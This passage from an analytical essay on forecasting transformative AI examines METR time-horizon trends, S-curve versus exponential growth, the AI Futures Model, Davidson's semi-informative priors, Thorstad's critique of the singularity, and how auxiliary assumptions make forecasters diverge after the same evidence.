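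Noise in individual measurements affects the trend less than one might expect. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human task times. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

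Errors that grow with the length of the task are more dangerous because they change the slope. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, part of the recent acceleration is a measurement error. The choice of statistical method also matters more at longer horizons. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

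It is also unclear how much progress a doubling represents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and it predicted held-out results better than the standard one. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result means that equal steps on METR's chart need not be equal amounts of progress. Nobody has enough tasks to know how much harder a 1,000-hour task is than a 100-hour one.

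### From a horizon to a date

Suppose the best model had a horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success in May 2026, and the threshold is a working month of 167 hours. The number of doublings needed is:

*log₂(167 / 3.1) = 5.8*

A working year of 2,000 hours is 9.3 doublings away. The dates then depend on how long each doubling takes.

| Threshold | Doublings | If each takes 4 months | If each takes 7 months |
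|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 23 months (April 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 37 months (June 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) |

The range of 23 to 65 months comes entirely from the choice of doubling time and threshold. The starting point of 3.1 hours matters much less. If it were wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the dates would move by only 1.2 doublings, or about five to eight months. A new model landing slightly above or below the line is therefore not very informative. One of the main time-horizon researchers, writing for METR (2026), similarly considers the most important results to be the slope of the long-run trend and the date at which it reached a working month, which was 2030 at the original pace.

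Each of these dates is an estimate of when models would pass a certain test if the trend continued. It is not yet a forecast of AGI or transformative AI.

### Exponentials and S-curves look alike at first

Growth that eventually levels off often follows an S-curve, which starts out almost exactly like an exponential. For the standard logistic S-curve, the relationship is simple:

*S-curve ÷ exponential = 1 − share of the ceiling reached*

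At 1% of its ceiling, the S-curve is 1% below the exponential it resembled at the start. It is 10% below at 10% of the ceiling and 50% below at half the ceiling. Going from 10% to half the ceiling takes only 3.2 of the original doubling times, or about 13 months if the doubling time is four months.

METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which is too wide to reveal the gap of a tenth between an exponential and an S-curve at a tenth of its ceiling. At that stage, a reading exactly on the exponential is only about 1.05 times more probable if the exponential is right than if the S-curve is, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. When the S-curve is at half its ceiling, a reading exactly on it would be about seven times more probable if the S-curve is right. Sceptics who expect growth to level off at a much higher point predict the same readings that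 believers often treat as confirmation of the exponential.

METR does not fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no slowdown and because tiny changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to estimate a ceiling from the data, but they do not show that there is no ceiling.

Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis have argued for years about whether technological progress as a whole will level off, as Fisher and Severini recount. Kurzweil took much of his data from Modis's own research. Modis thinks that anything subject to competition runs into natural limits or diminishing returns, and that Kurzweil has therefore mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long progress will take to level off.

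Modis, who said he had probably fitted more S-curves than anyone in history, fitted one to internet use in 2005. The curve levelled off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States the figure is now around 92% and still rising. Modis had described his estimate as notional, and he was right about the general shape, since internet use cannot go above 100%. But his ceiling was at least 20 points too low, even though he knew the highest possible value. Nobody knows the highest possible value for AI's abilities, so a ceiling estimated from the early part of an AI curve deserves even less trust.

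Fisher and Severini add that an S-curve is a natural model for a percentage but a poor one for the whole history of technology, where the limit depends on events the curve does not explain. The same objection applies to an exponential. Whether progress will slow depends on what is driving it, which we cannot infer from the shape of the curve so far.

### Testing the curves on data they have not seen

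A fairer way to compare curves is to fit them to early data and see how well they predict later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April with eight curves and four measures of AI ability. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

The measures were METR's horizon, Epoch's own Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks into one number), an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single steady trend since 2023. A pair of straight lines did best overall, with one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for earlier models. Epoch used the logarithm of METR's horizon, so a straight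 line for that measure means exponential growth. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as earlier models.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

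Epoch's test is good evidence that the acceleration on the other measures was real, but much weaker evidence about 2030. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, including some that bend upwards more and more steeply. Epoch never tested a prediction more than a year ahead, and curves that agree for a year can be far apart after four.

### What would keep the line going

Epoch's result suggests a cause for the acceleration. Around the time reasoning models appeared, companies let models use more computing power when answering and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can in most coding and mathematics, and the three measures that accelerated mostly cover those two subjects.

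A sceptic can argue that this was a one-off gain. A company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while that spending is a small part of its budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget. No company can triple its budget every year for long, because after five years the budget would be 243 times larger. On this view, the doubling time should drift back towards seven months or more. Believers can answer that researchers have repeatedly found new sources of improvement, and that AI systems now help to look for the next one. The sceptic's argument gives a reason why the recent pace might end, but doesn't show when.

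In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seemed to represent six months of progress in two, and Todd considered five explanations. The jump might have been a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up after a lag, or it might have used an unusually large amount of computing power to train the model. The model might also have learned general skills of planning and correcting errors that work on tasks of any length, or AI might already have been speeding up Anthropic's research. Only these last two explanations would lead us to expect the acceleration to continue, and Todd found a fluke and catching up most plausible.

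He also noticed that combined figures can mislead. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies (not counting Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total's growth would have sped up even if each company had kept growing at a steady rate, because Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. If Anthropic's growth then slowed to OpenAI's rate, the apparent acceleration would disappear.

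### Does the measure track real work?

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can mark the answers. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

AI models' abilities also vary widely between kinds of work. According to the METR author, horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. If both grew at the same rate, computer use would be 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind, or roughly two to four years. The same author put one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. This variation matters more for forecasts of transformative AI, which would have to affect most of the economy, than for forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher, whose work is closer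 to METR's tasks.

METR's November update added tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so these failures count against the earliest predicted dates for a superhuman AI researcher. But the results come from a single date, so they give little indication of how quickly models are improving at these tasks.

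In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes the strongest claim of this kind. He compared extrapolated METR horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons at 80% success were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures were about 12 and 9 minutes.

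If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would delay any given threshold by about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace. Naam thinks the gap is growing. That would be worse for early forecasts, because progress on real work would then follow a slower trend.

His comparison has weaknesses, though. The 26.7-hour figure is a conversion from Epoch's index, not a METR measurement. If the horizon was 3.1 hours in May, a four-month doubling time would give only about 6 hours by September, so the conversion may account for a good part of the gap. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks inside these companies may have been impossible. If more than one request in five lacks essential information, even a very able model cannot succeed 80% of the time at any task length, so its 80% horizon will be tiny. Naam has good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do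 at work, but his figures for how much are less reliable.

### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Project uses trends like these in a simulation called the AI Futures Model. The model's first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains how the model estimates when this milestone will be reached.

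In the original version, the forecaster chooses the time horizon an automated coder would need. The model uses METR's trend to work out how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better software) that horizon requires, then estimates when the leading company will have it. Lifland and his co-authors say this method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend will bend upwards.

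Both problems have a large effect on the dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that brings the threshold about six months closer without any change in the trend.

Whether doublings speed up or slow down matters even more. If the next doubling takes four months and every later one takes the same time, the horizon grows from 3.1 hours to a working year in 37 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in about 25 months and becomes infinite after 40. If each takes 10% longer, it reaches a working year in about 57 months. The METR author reports that changing this rate of speedup or slowdown in the AI Futures Model can move the predicted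 arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for choosing the right value.

One argument for an upward bend in the trend is that AGI could presumably do tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. Another is that someone who has learned to plan and correct mistakes over several weeks may need few new skills to do so over several months. A reader of Todd's post replied that this is plainly untrue of people, since a junior developer who can handle a project of several weeks cannot automatically lead one that lasts years. The reply is persuasive about the next few doublings, but it doesn't address the first argument, which implies only that the bend must come at some time before AGI.

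Because of these problems, Lifland and his co-authors now prefer a method that uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2 at that time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

*log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 21 months*

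That gives May 2028. The threshold is less arbitrary than a time horizon, but the starting uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in a survey, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. With the same doubling time and threshold, a starting uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

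A third method extrapolates revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and his co-authors find somewhat encouraging. The agreement should be only a little encouraging, because better coding models raise all three quantities at once, and the same people chose the thresholds.

Their overall forecasts in August, which assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, show how much judgement remains after the modelling.

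| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people built the model together and follow the same data, but their medians are about two years apart, and the dates by which they are 90% confident are four decades apart. In November, all three moved their forecasts for the harder milestone of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published.

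### When to give up on a trend

Forecasters learn most from a trend if they decide in advance what would count against it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had thought that very fast progress might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. It did not, and he concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Todd said in the spring that a six-hour horizon at 80% success for Mythos would be a sign of acceleration. If the May figure was 3.1 hours, Mythos did not reach that mark. Cotra, by contrast, decided by early March 2026 that her January median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year was much too low.

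The most obvious reason to drop a trend is that new results fall below it, but a shortfall takes time to show up. A four-month doubling time implies eightfold growth in a year, and a seven-month doubling time 3.3-fold. The two differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year, which is barely outside METR's usual error bars, and by a factor of 6 after two. One disappointing model should therefore lower confidence in the trend only slightly. If several leading models show no increase at all over a year, no one should remain confident in four-month doublings, provided the tests still include tasks hard enough to show an increase.

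The cause of a trend can also fail before the change appears in the data. If investment in computing fell sharply, or if the gains from reinforcement learning shrank and nothing replaced them, a forecaster should stop extrapolating the trend at once, even if the latest models still fit it, because those models would reflect spending and ideas from a year or two earlier.

A trend can also continue but stop being useful as evidence. If horizons keep doubling while each new generation of models is hardly any better at open-ended work, such as designing evaluations, the horizon no longer measures the ability to do work. If models reach a horizon of one working month at 80% success and AI companies still need their engineers for the same jobs, the threshold was too low, and a forecaster may have good reasons to raise it to a working year. But a forecaster who would move the threshold after any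 result is no longer using the trend as evidence. Sceptics who expect an S-curve should likewise name a ceiling, as Modis did, and abandon that ceiling if the measurements pass it.

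## Where to start: prior probabilities and the burden of proof

Bayes's rule determines how far a piece of evidence should move a forecaster, but not what prior the forecaster should start with. People usually choose a prior by finding a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question, and using the share that succeeded.

A bank considering a loan to a new restaurant can start from the share of new restaurants that close within five years. If this one belongs to a successful chain, the bank can count only branches of chains, which will probably give a lower figure. With thousands of restaurants on record, it can also check which reference class predicts better. Forecasters of transformative AI have no such records, and their choice of class can change the prior by a factor of ten or more.

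### Four classes and what they imply

Sceptics often start by arguing that researchers have wrongly promised human-level machines since the 1950s, so the latest promises are probably wrong too. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, argues that there were fewer of these failures than people think. Hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs with a narrow commercial purpose. Failed forecasts are also weak evidence about the technology. If the forecasters were guessing, we should ignore forecasts made the same way, which only returns the probability to what it would be without them.

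A wider reference class contains every claim that "this time is different". Founders say their startup will be the next Google and presidential candidates promise to end partisanship, and nearly all of them are wrong. This class gives a very low prior, but it would have given powered flight the same prior in 1900. It is useful mainly as a warning not to treat a speaker's enthusiasm as evidence.

Believers tend to prefer to compare AGI with other major technologies that a scientific field is actively trying to build. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, takes this approach. It lists 11 major advances that such fields achieved, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out goals that fields have pursued for a century without success, a bias Davidson tries to correct for. Without that correction, the median might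 suggest that AGI is nearly due, since AI research began in 1956.

Past changes in the growth of the world economy form another reference class, which contains only the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Two in roughly 10,000 years is a 0.2% chance per decade. But technology hardly advanced in most of those years. When Davidson made the chance in each year proportional to that year's technological progress, the same two events gave about 1 in 130 for a recent year, or 7% per decade, which is nearly 40 times higher. He treats this as an upper limit for AGI, because some other technology might be the next to transform the economy.

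### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Many people respond to forecasts of transformative AI this century by saying that the idea is wild and so needs very good arguments. Karnofsky had the same reaction. He thinks it usually rests on a simple comparison that makes the claim look improbable, so he went through the likely comparisons to see how low a prior each one supports. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He mainly had in mind systems that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

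The harshest comparison targets a larger claim by Karnofsky, that this may be the most important century in history, which he gave a 15% to 30% chance. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on what counts as human. If their future is as long as their past, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replies that ours is not a random century, since the world economy has grown more in the past 200 years than in all earlier history. He still ends up with a prior of about 1 in 1,000, roughly a hundred times too low for his claim, so he needs other evidence to support it. Forecasting transformative AI does not require that evidence, though, because it could arrive in a century that was not the most important in history.

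Economic growth gives sceptics a better argument. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and growth in the richest countries shows no sign of accelerating. Karnofsky concedes that this makes him doubt forecasts for 2036 or earlier. But he points out that growth sped up over most of earlier history, and that one projection of the longer trend reaches explosive growth, above 30% a year, between 2043 and 2065. The projection's author warned that the model behind it cannot fully account for changes as sudden as the industrial revolution. A sceptic can extrapolate from the last 200 years and a believer from the last 10,000, and neither period is obviously the better choice.

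Karnofsky concludes that forecasts of transformative AI do not face an enormous burden of proof. One objection is that he chose the comparisons himself, and that Open Philanthropy, which he helped run, produced most of the research he relied on. He disclosed this, and outside academics reviewed several of the reports. But Karnofsky acknowledges in *AI Timelines* that nobody had reviewed the report on the history of AI hype.

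A more serious objection concerns Karnofsky's answer to an imagined reader who finds the discussion small and insular, and would rather wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have reached a consensus like the one on climate change. He replies that there may be no time to wait, and that critics will look harder for flaws in a claim that people take seriously. He adds that some people presumably will live in the most important century, so we should distrust any reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. But reasoning that gives the wrong answer in that century can still be right in a thousand others. His replies are good reasons to investigate transformative AI, or even prepare for it, before the evidence is strong, but they do not make it more probable.

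### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson tries to find a prior using as little information about AI as possible. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort people put into AI each year and whether they had built AGI. He defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than the human.

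He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. It puts that chance at one half before the first trial, and lowers it after every failure. After *n* failures, the chance in the next year is 1 in *n* + 2. If we count 70 failed years from 1957 to 2026, the chance for 2027 is 1 in 72, and the chance of failing ten more times in a row is:

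*71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 = 88%*

That leaves a 12% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But the same rule would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed so quickly, so Davidson lets the first-year chance, *f*, take lower values. After *n* years of failure:

*P(success within m more years) = m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)*

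| First-year chance (*f*) | Years for an even chance, as seen at the start | Chance in the first 10 years | Chance in the next 10 years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 91% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Davidson favours a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. At 1/300, a serious scientific field has a 25% chance of reaching such a goal in its first hundred years. He calls all his arguments for this range fairly weak, and says a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

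Seventy years of failure cut Laplace's figure from 91% to 12%, but the figure for *f* = 1/300 only from 3.2% to 2.6%. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from the fact that it hasn't arrived yet. The long record of failure is therefore a good argument against people who expected quick success, but it can't justify a very low probability today. That would have to come from an initial belief that AGI was extremely hard.

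The choice of start year also matters surprisingly little. Davidson's original calculation used a first-year chance of 1/300 and gave a probability of 4.2% for the 16 years from 2020 to 2036. A sceptic could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and if every year since then counts equally, the figure falls to about 0.2%. But when Davidson gave less weight to years in which technology or the economy barely changed, it rose to about 3%.

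A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method "useless", because AI research had no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson agrees that the trials are unrealistic, but argues that his results depend on the numbers he puts in, not on the trials. When he assumed that AGI requires several independent achievements, but kept the chance of success in the first century the same, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to between 5.4% and 6.9%.

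Another comment, on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, is that the same prior should work for other technologies people are seeking, such as mind reading or greatly extended lifespans. Davidson uses this to check the prior. If researchers are pursuing ten transformative technologies and we expect, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade, the first-year chance for each should be below about 1/100.

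### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation, counting each 1% increase in the total time researchers have spent on AI as a trial. He set the first-trial chance so that a field growing at a typical 4.3% a year would get the same answer as before. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, which doubles its total effort about every seven years, compared with every 16 for a typical field. The next decade therefore contains more trials than a decade in a typical field would. The past contains more failed trials too, but when the first-trial chance is low, they lower the estimate by less than the extra future trials raise it. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%.

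Defining a trial as a 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop a single AI system raises the figure further, to 15%. Part of this rise comes from a different assumption, that serious attempts began only when computers approached the power of a brain. By Davidson's figures, the most computing power used on one system grew by nearly 18 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020. If computing became a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and someone spent $100 billion on one system, it would grow by more than six further factors of ten, over a third of the earlier growth in a quarter of the time. Davidson's more cautious assumption was that no one would spend more than $100 million on one system. That now looks much too low, since AI companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars.

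He gave equal initial weight to years, research effort and computing power, and set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18% by 2036. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

That 4.6% is a reasonable prior for someone who knows nothing about what AI systems can do. The LEAP experts' answers imply roughly 20% by 2039. To get from that prior to 20%, allowing for the three extra years, they would need evidence four or five times more probable if AGI is coming by then than if it is not, which does not seem like a lot. But a forecaster who starts from Davidson's figure has to avoid counting anything twice. The figure already includes growth in computing power, so news that computing power is growing as expected should not raise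 it.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues for a much more demanding standard of evidence. He challenges the claim that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

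Thorstad starts from the premise that the claim that growth of this kind will be sustained is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth usually slows down. A famous 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but it is a little over 8 billion. In the discussion under *Summary*, a post that condenses the paper, one reader replies that economic growth has accelerated over the very long run, so expecting more acceleration is not extraordinary. That is fair if the long run is the right reference class, and Karnofsky's dispute over the last 200 years was about the same question.

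Thorstad's next premise is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep computer chips improving at the same pace grew eighteenfold. He expects AI research to become harder too, whoever does it, because the easy discoveries run out.

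The same reader accepts this but denies that progress must slow, because the number of AI researchers might grow faster than the difficulty. Economists measure this balance with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Suppose each doubling in efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. If *r* is 1.25, each doubling takes 74% more work than the last but 13% less time. If *r* is 0.8, each takes 19% more time, and progress slows. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates for three areas of AI that fall on both sides of 1, based on very imperfect data. Thorstad's premise is probably true, but it does not settle whether growth would accelerate.

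He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster. It would be hard to build chip factories and power stations a thousand times faster. This is a strong objection to growth over a few days or months, but a tenfold increase in the pace of research could still transform an economy.

Physical limits also give him reason for doubt. The smallest transistors were already only about ten atoms wide, and packing in more of them makes chips overheat. These limits imply a ceiling, but the human brain runs on only about 20 watts, so the ceiling is not near human ability.

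Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-millionfold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. An extra 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that does grow exponentially. A year later, METR published one, called the time horizon, though equal steps on it may not represent equal amounts of progress.

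Thorstad then argues that the singularity's best-known defenders have not overcome these doubts. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and that Turing may have been a better designer than more intelligent people. He also objects that Bostrom assumes computers doubled in capability every 18 months with a constant research effort, when the effort had grown enormously. Both criticisms seem right.

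His paper is less useful to someone who doubts that transformative AI will arrive soon. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and he sets aside weaker claims about economic growth, which he says deserve "serious consideration".

### How extraordinary does the evidence have to be?

In a footnote, Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior. His slogan is correct on that definition, because it follows from Bayes's rule. But it can't help anyone decide whether a claim is extraordinary, since that already requires a prior. People also use "extraordinary" for anything dramatic, and a dramatic event can be quite likely, as a moon landing within the year was by early 1969.

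To lift a claim to 50%, evidence needs a likelihood ratio equal to the odds against it, which is (1 − prior) ÷ prior.

| Claim and source of the prior | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within ten years, Laplace's rule | 12% | 7 |
| AGI within ten years, *f* = 1/100 | 5.6% | 17 |
| AGI within ten years, *f* = 1/300 | 2.6% | 37 |
| AGI within ten years, *f* = 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 107 |
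| AGI within one year, *f* = 1/300 | 0.27% | 369 |
| A random century is the most important, high estimate | 0.1% | 999 |
| A random century is the most important, low estimate | 0.001% | 99,999 |

A likelihood ratio of 37 is strong evidence, but not extraordinary. A medical test that detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 2.5% of healthy people has a ratio of 36. Even enormous ratios can come from ordinary sources. A particular set of lottery numbers may have a 1 in 14 million chance of winning, yet people rightly believe the newspaper that prints the result, because a misprint would hardly ever produce exactly those numbers.

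Evidence about AI is harder to use because nobody knows its error rate. Five independent findings, each twice as probable if AGI is near as if it is not, would together multiply the odds by 32. But signs of AI progress tend to rise together, so five of them may count for little more than two independent ones. An earlier date also requires stronger evidence. With *f* = 1/300, a forecaster who expects AGI next year needs evidence ten times as strong as one who expects it within a decade.

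### Does the sceptic have to prove anything?

Someone who rejects a 40% chance of AGI by 2036 has to give another probability, and may have to defend it. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears the burden of proof, so a jury that isn't convinced acquits, but forecasters have no such default. Fisher and Severini's questions about foresight and the pace of innovation are also as hard for sceptics to answer as for believers.

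After 70 failures, even Laplace's rule gives AGI only a 17% chance of arriving within fifteen years, and *f* = 1/300 gives 4%. A moderate sceptic, who thinks AGI unlikely in that time, can start from these figures and wait for believers to produce specific evidence.

Near-certainty is harder to justify. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, thinks reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter called fergusq replied that the chance in any single decade is "way less than 1%", so the burden of proof falls on whoever claims otherwise. Davidson's formula shows roughly what such confidence implies, though it covers AGI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. For the chance of AGI in the next ten years to be 1%, *f*, the first-year chance, has to be about 1/920. This means that, as of 1956, AGI would have taken about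 nine centuries to reach even odds of arriving. For a 0.1% chance, it would have taken almost ten thousand years. Davidson thinks a first-year chance below 1/3,000 would be hard to justify.

Sceptics can avoid such an extreme prior if they have specific evidence that AGI is far off. Fergusq argues that current systems can't assess their own weaknesses and efficiently learn what they lack, and that most of the ideas behind them are old. He also points out that Ada Lovelace and Luigi Menabrea were discussing what a planned computer could do in the 1840s, a century before anyone built a general-purpose electronic one. Chappell answers that Lovelace and Menabrea could have given rapid progress a 1% chance and still been 99% sure of hitting an obstacle. He also thinks the present would rank among the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence, which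 makes superintelligence more likely to arrive now than in an average decade. That seems right, but it supports only a modest increase in the prior and doesn't tell us when superintelligence will arrive.

Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, objects that nobody could show a 2% forecast to be wrong. If the decade passes without AGI, a person who gave it 2% and one who gave it 0.002% will both feel vindicated. That outcome is only 1.02 times more probable on the lower figure, so it would hardly help us choose between them. A decade without AGI would be stronger evidence against a believer who had said 60%, since it is about 2.5 times more probable on the 2% view.

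## Why the same evidence can leave people further apart

Two forecasters who agree on how strong a piece of evidence is should multiply their odds by the same factor, whatever their priors. Forecasters often disagree about this, because a test score or a company announcement bears on the arrival of transformative AI only if certain other beliefs, called auxiliary assumptions, are true. For instance, the test has to measure something that matters at work, and the developer must not have trained the model on the answers.

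### One benchmark, two readings

Suppose an AI model passes a hard benchmark of office work. Beforehand, a believer gave fast AI progress a 50% chance and a sceptic gave it 10%. They agree that if the benchmark tracks real work, a pass by now had a probability of 0.9 under fast progress and 0.3 under slow progress. If it does not, the probability was 0.6 either way, so a pass says nothing about speed. They disagree about the benchmark itself. The believer is 80% sure that it tracks real work, and the sceptic only 20% sure. For the believer:

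*P(pass if progress is fast) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84*

*P(pass if progress is slow) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36*

The likelihood ratio is 0.84 divided by 0.36, or 2.3. The same sum with the sceptic's figures gives 1.2.

| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, before the result | 50% | 10% |
| Confidence that the benchmark tracks real work | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a pass if progress is fast | 84% | 66% |
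| Chance of a pass if progress is slow | 36% | 54% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Fast progress, after the result | 70% | 12% |

The gap between them grows from 40 percentage points to 58, though neither reasoned badly. Some of that growth comes from measuring in percentage points. If both had been 50% sure of the benchmark, the gap would still have grown to 47 points, with the believer at about 63% and the sceptic at about 16%. But the believer's odds also rise from 9 times the sceptic's to 17 times, entirely because they have different opinions of the benchmark.

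The result also changes what the sceptic thinks of the benchmark. Someone who expects slow progress would expect models to take longer to pass a good benchmark, so the early pass suggests to them that this one was not very good. The sceptic's confidence in it drops from 20% to 13%, while the believer's stays at 80%. If a model then passes a second benchmark with the same strengths or flaws, the two move further apart, as the believer rises to 83% and the sceptic to only 14%.

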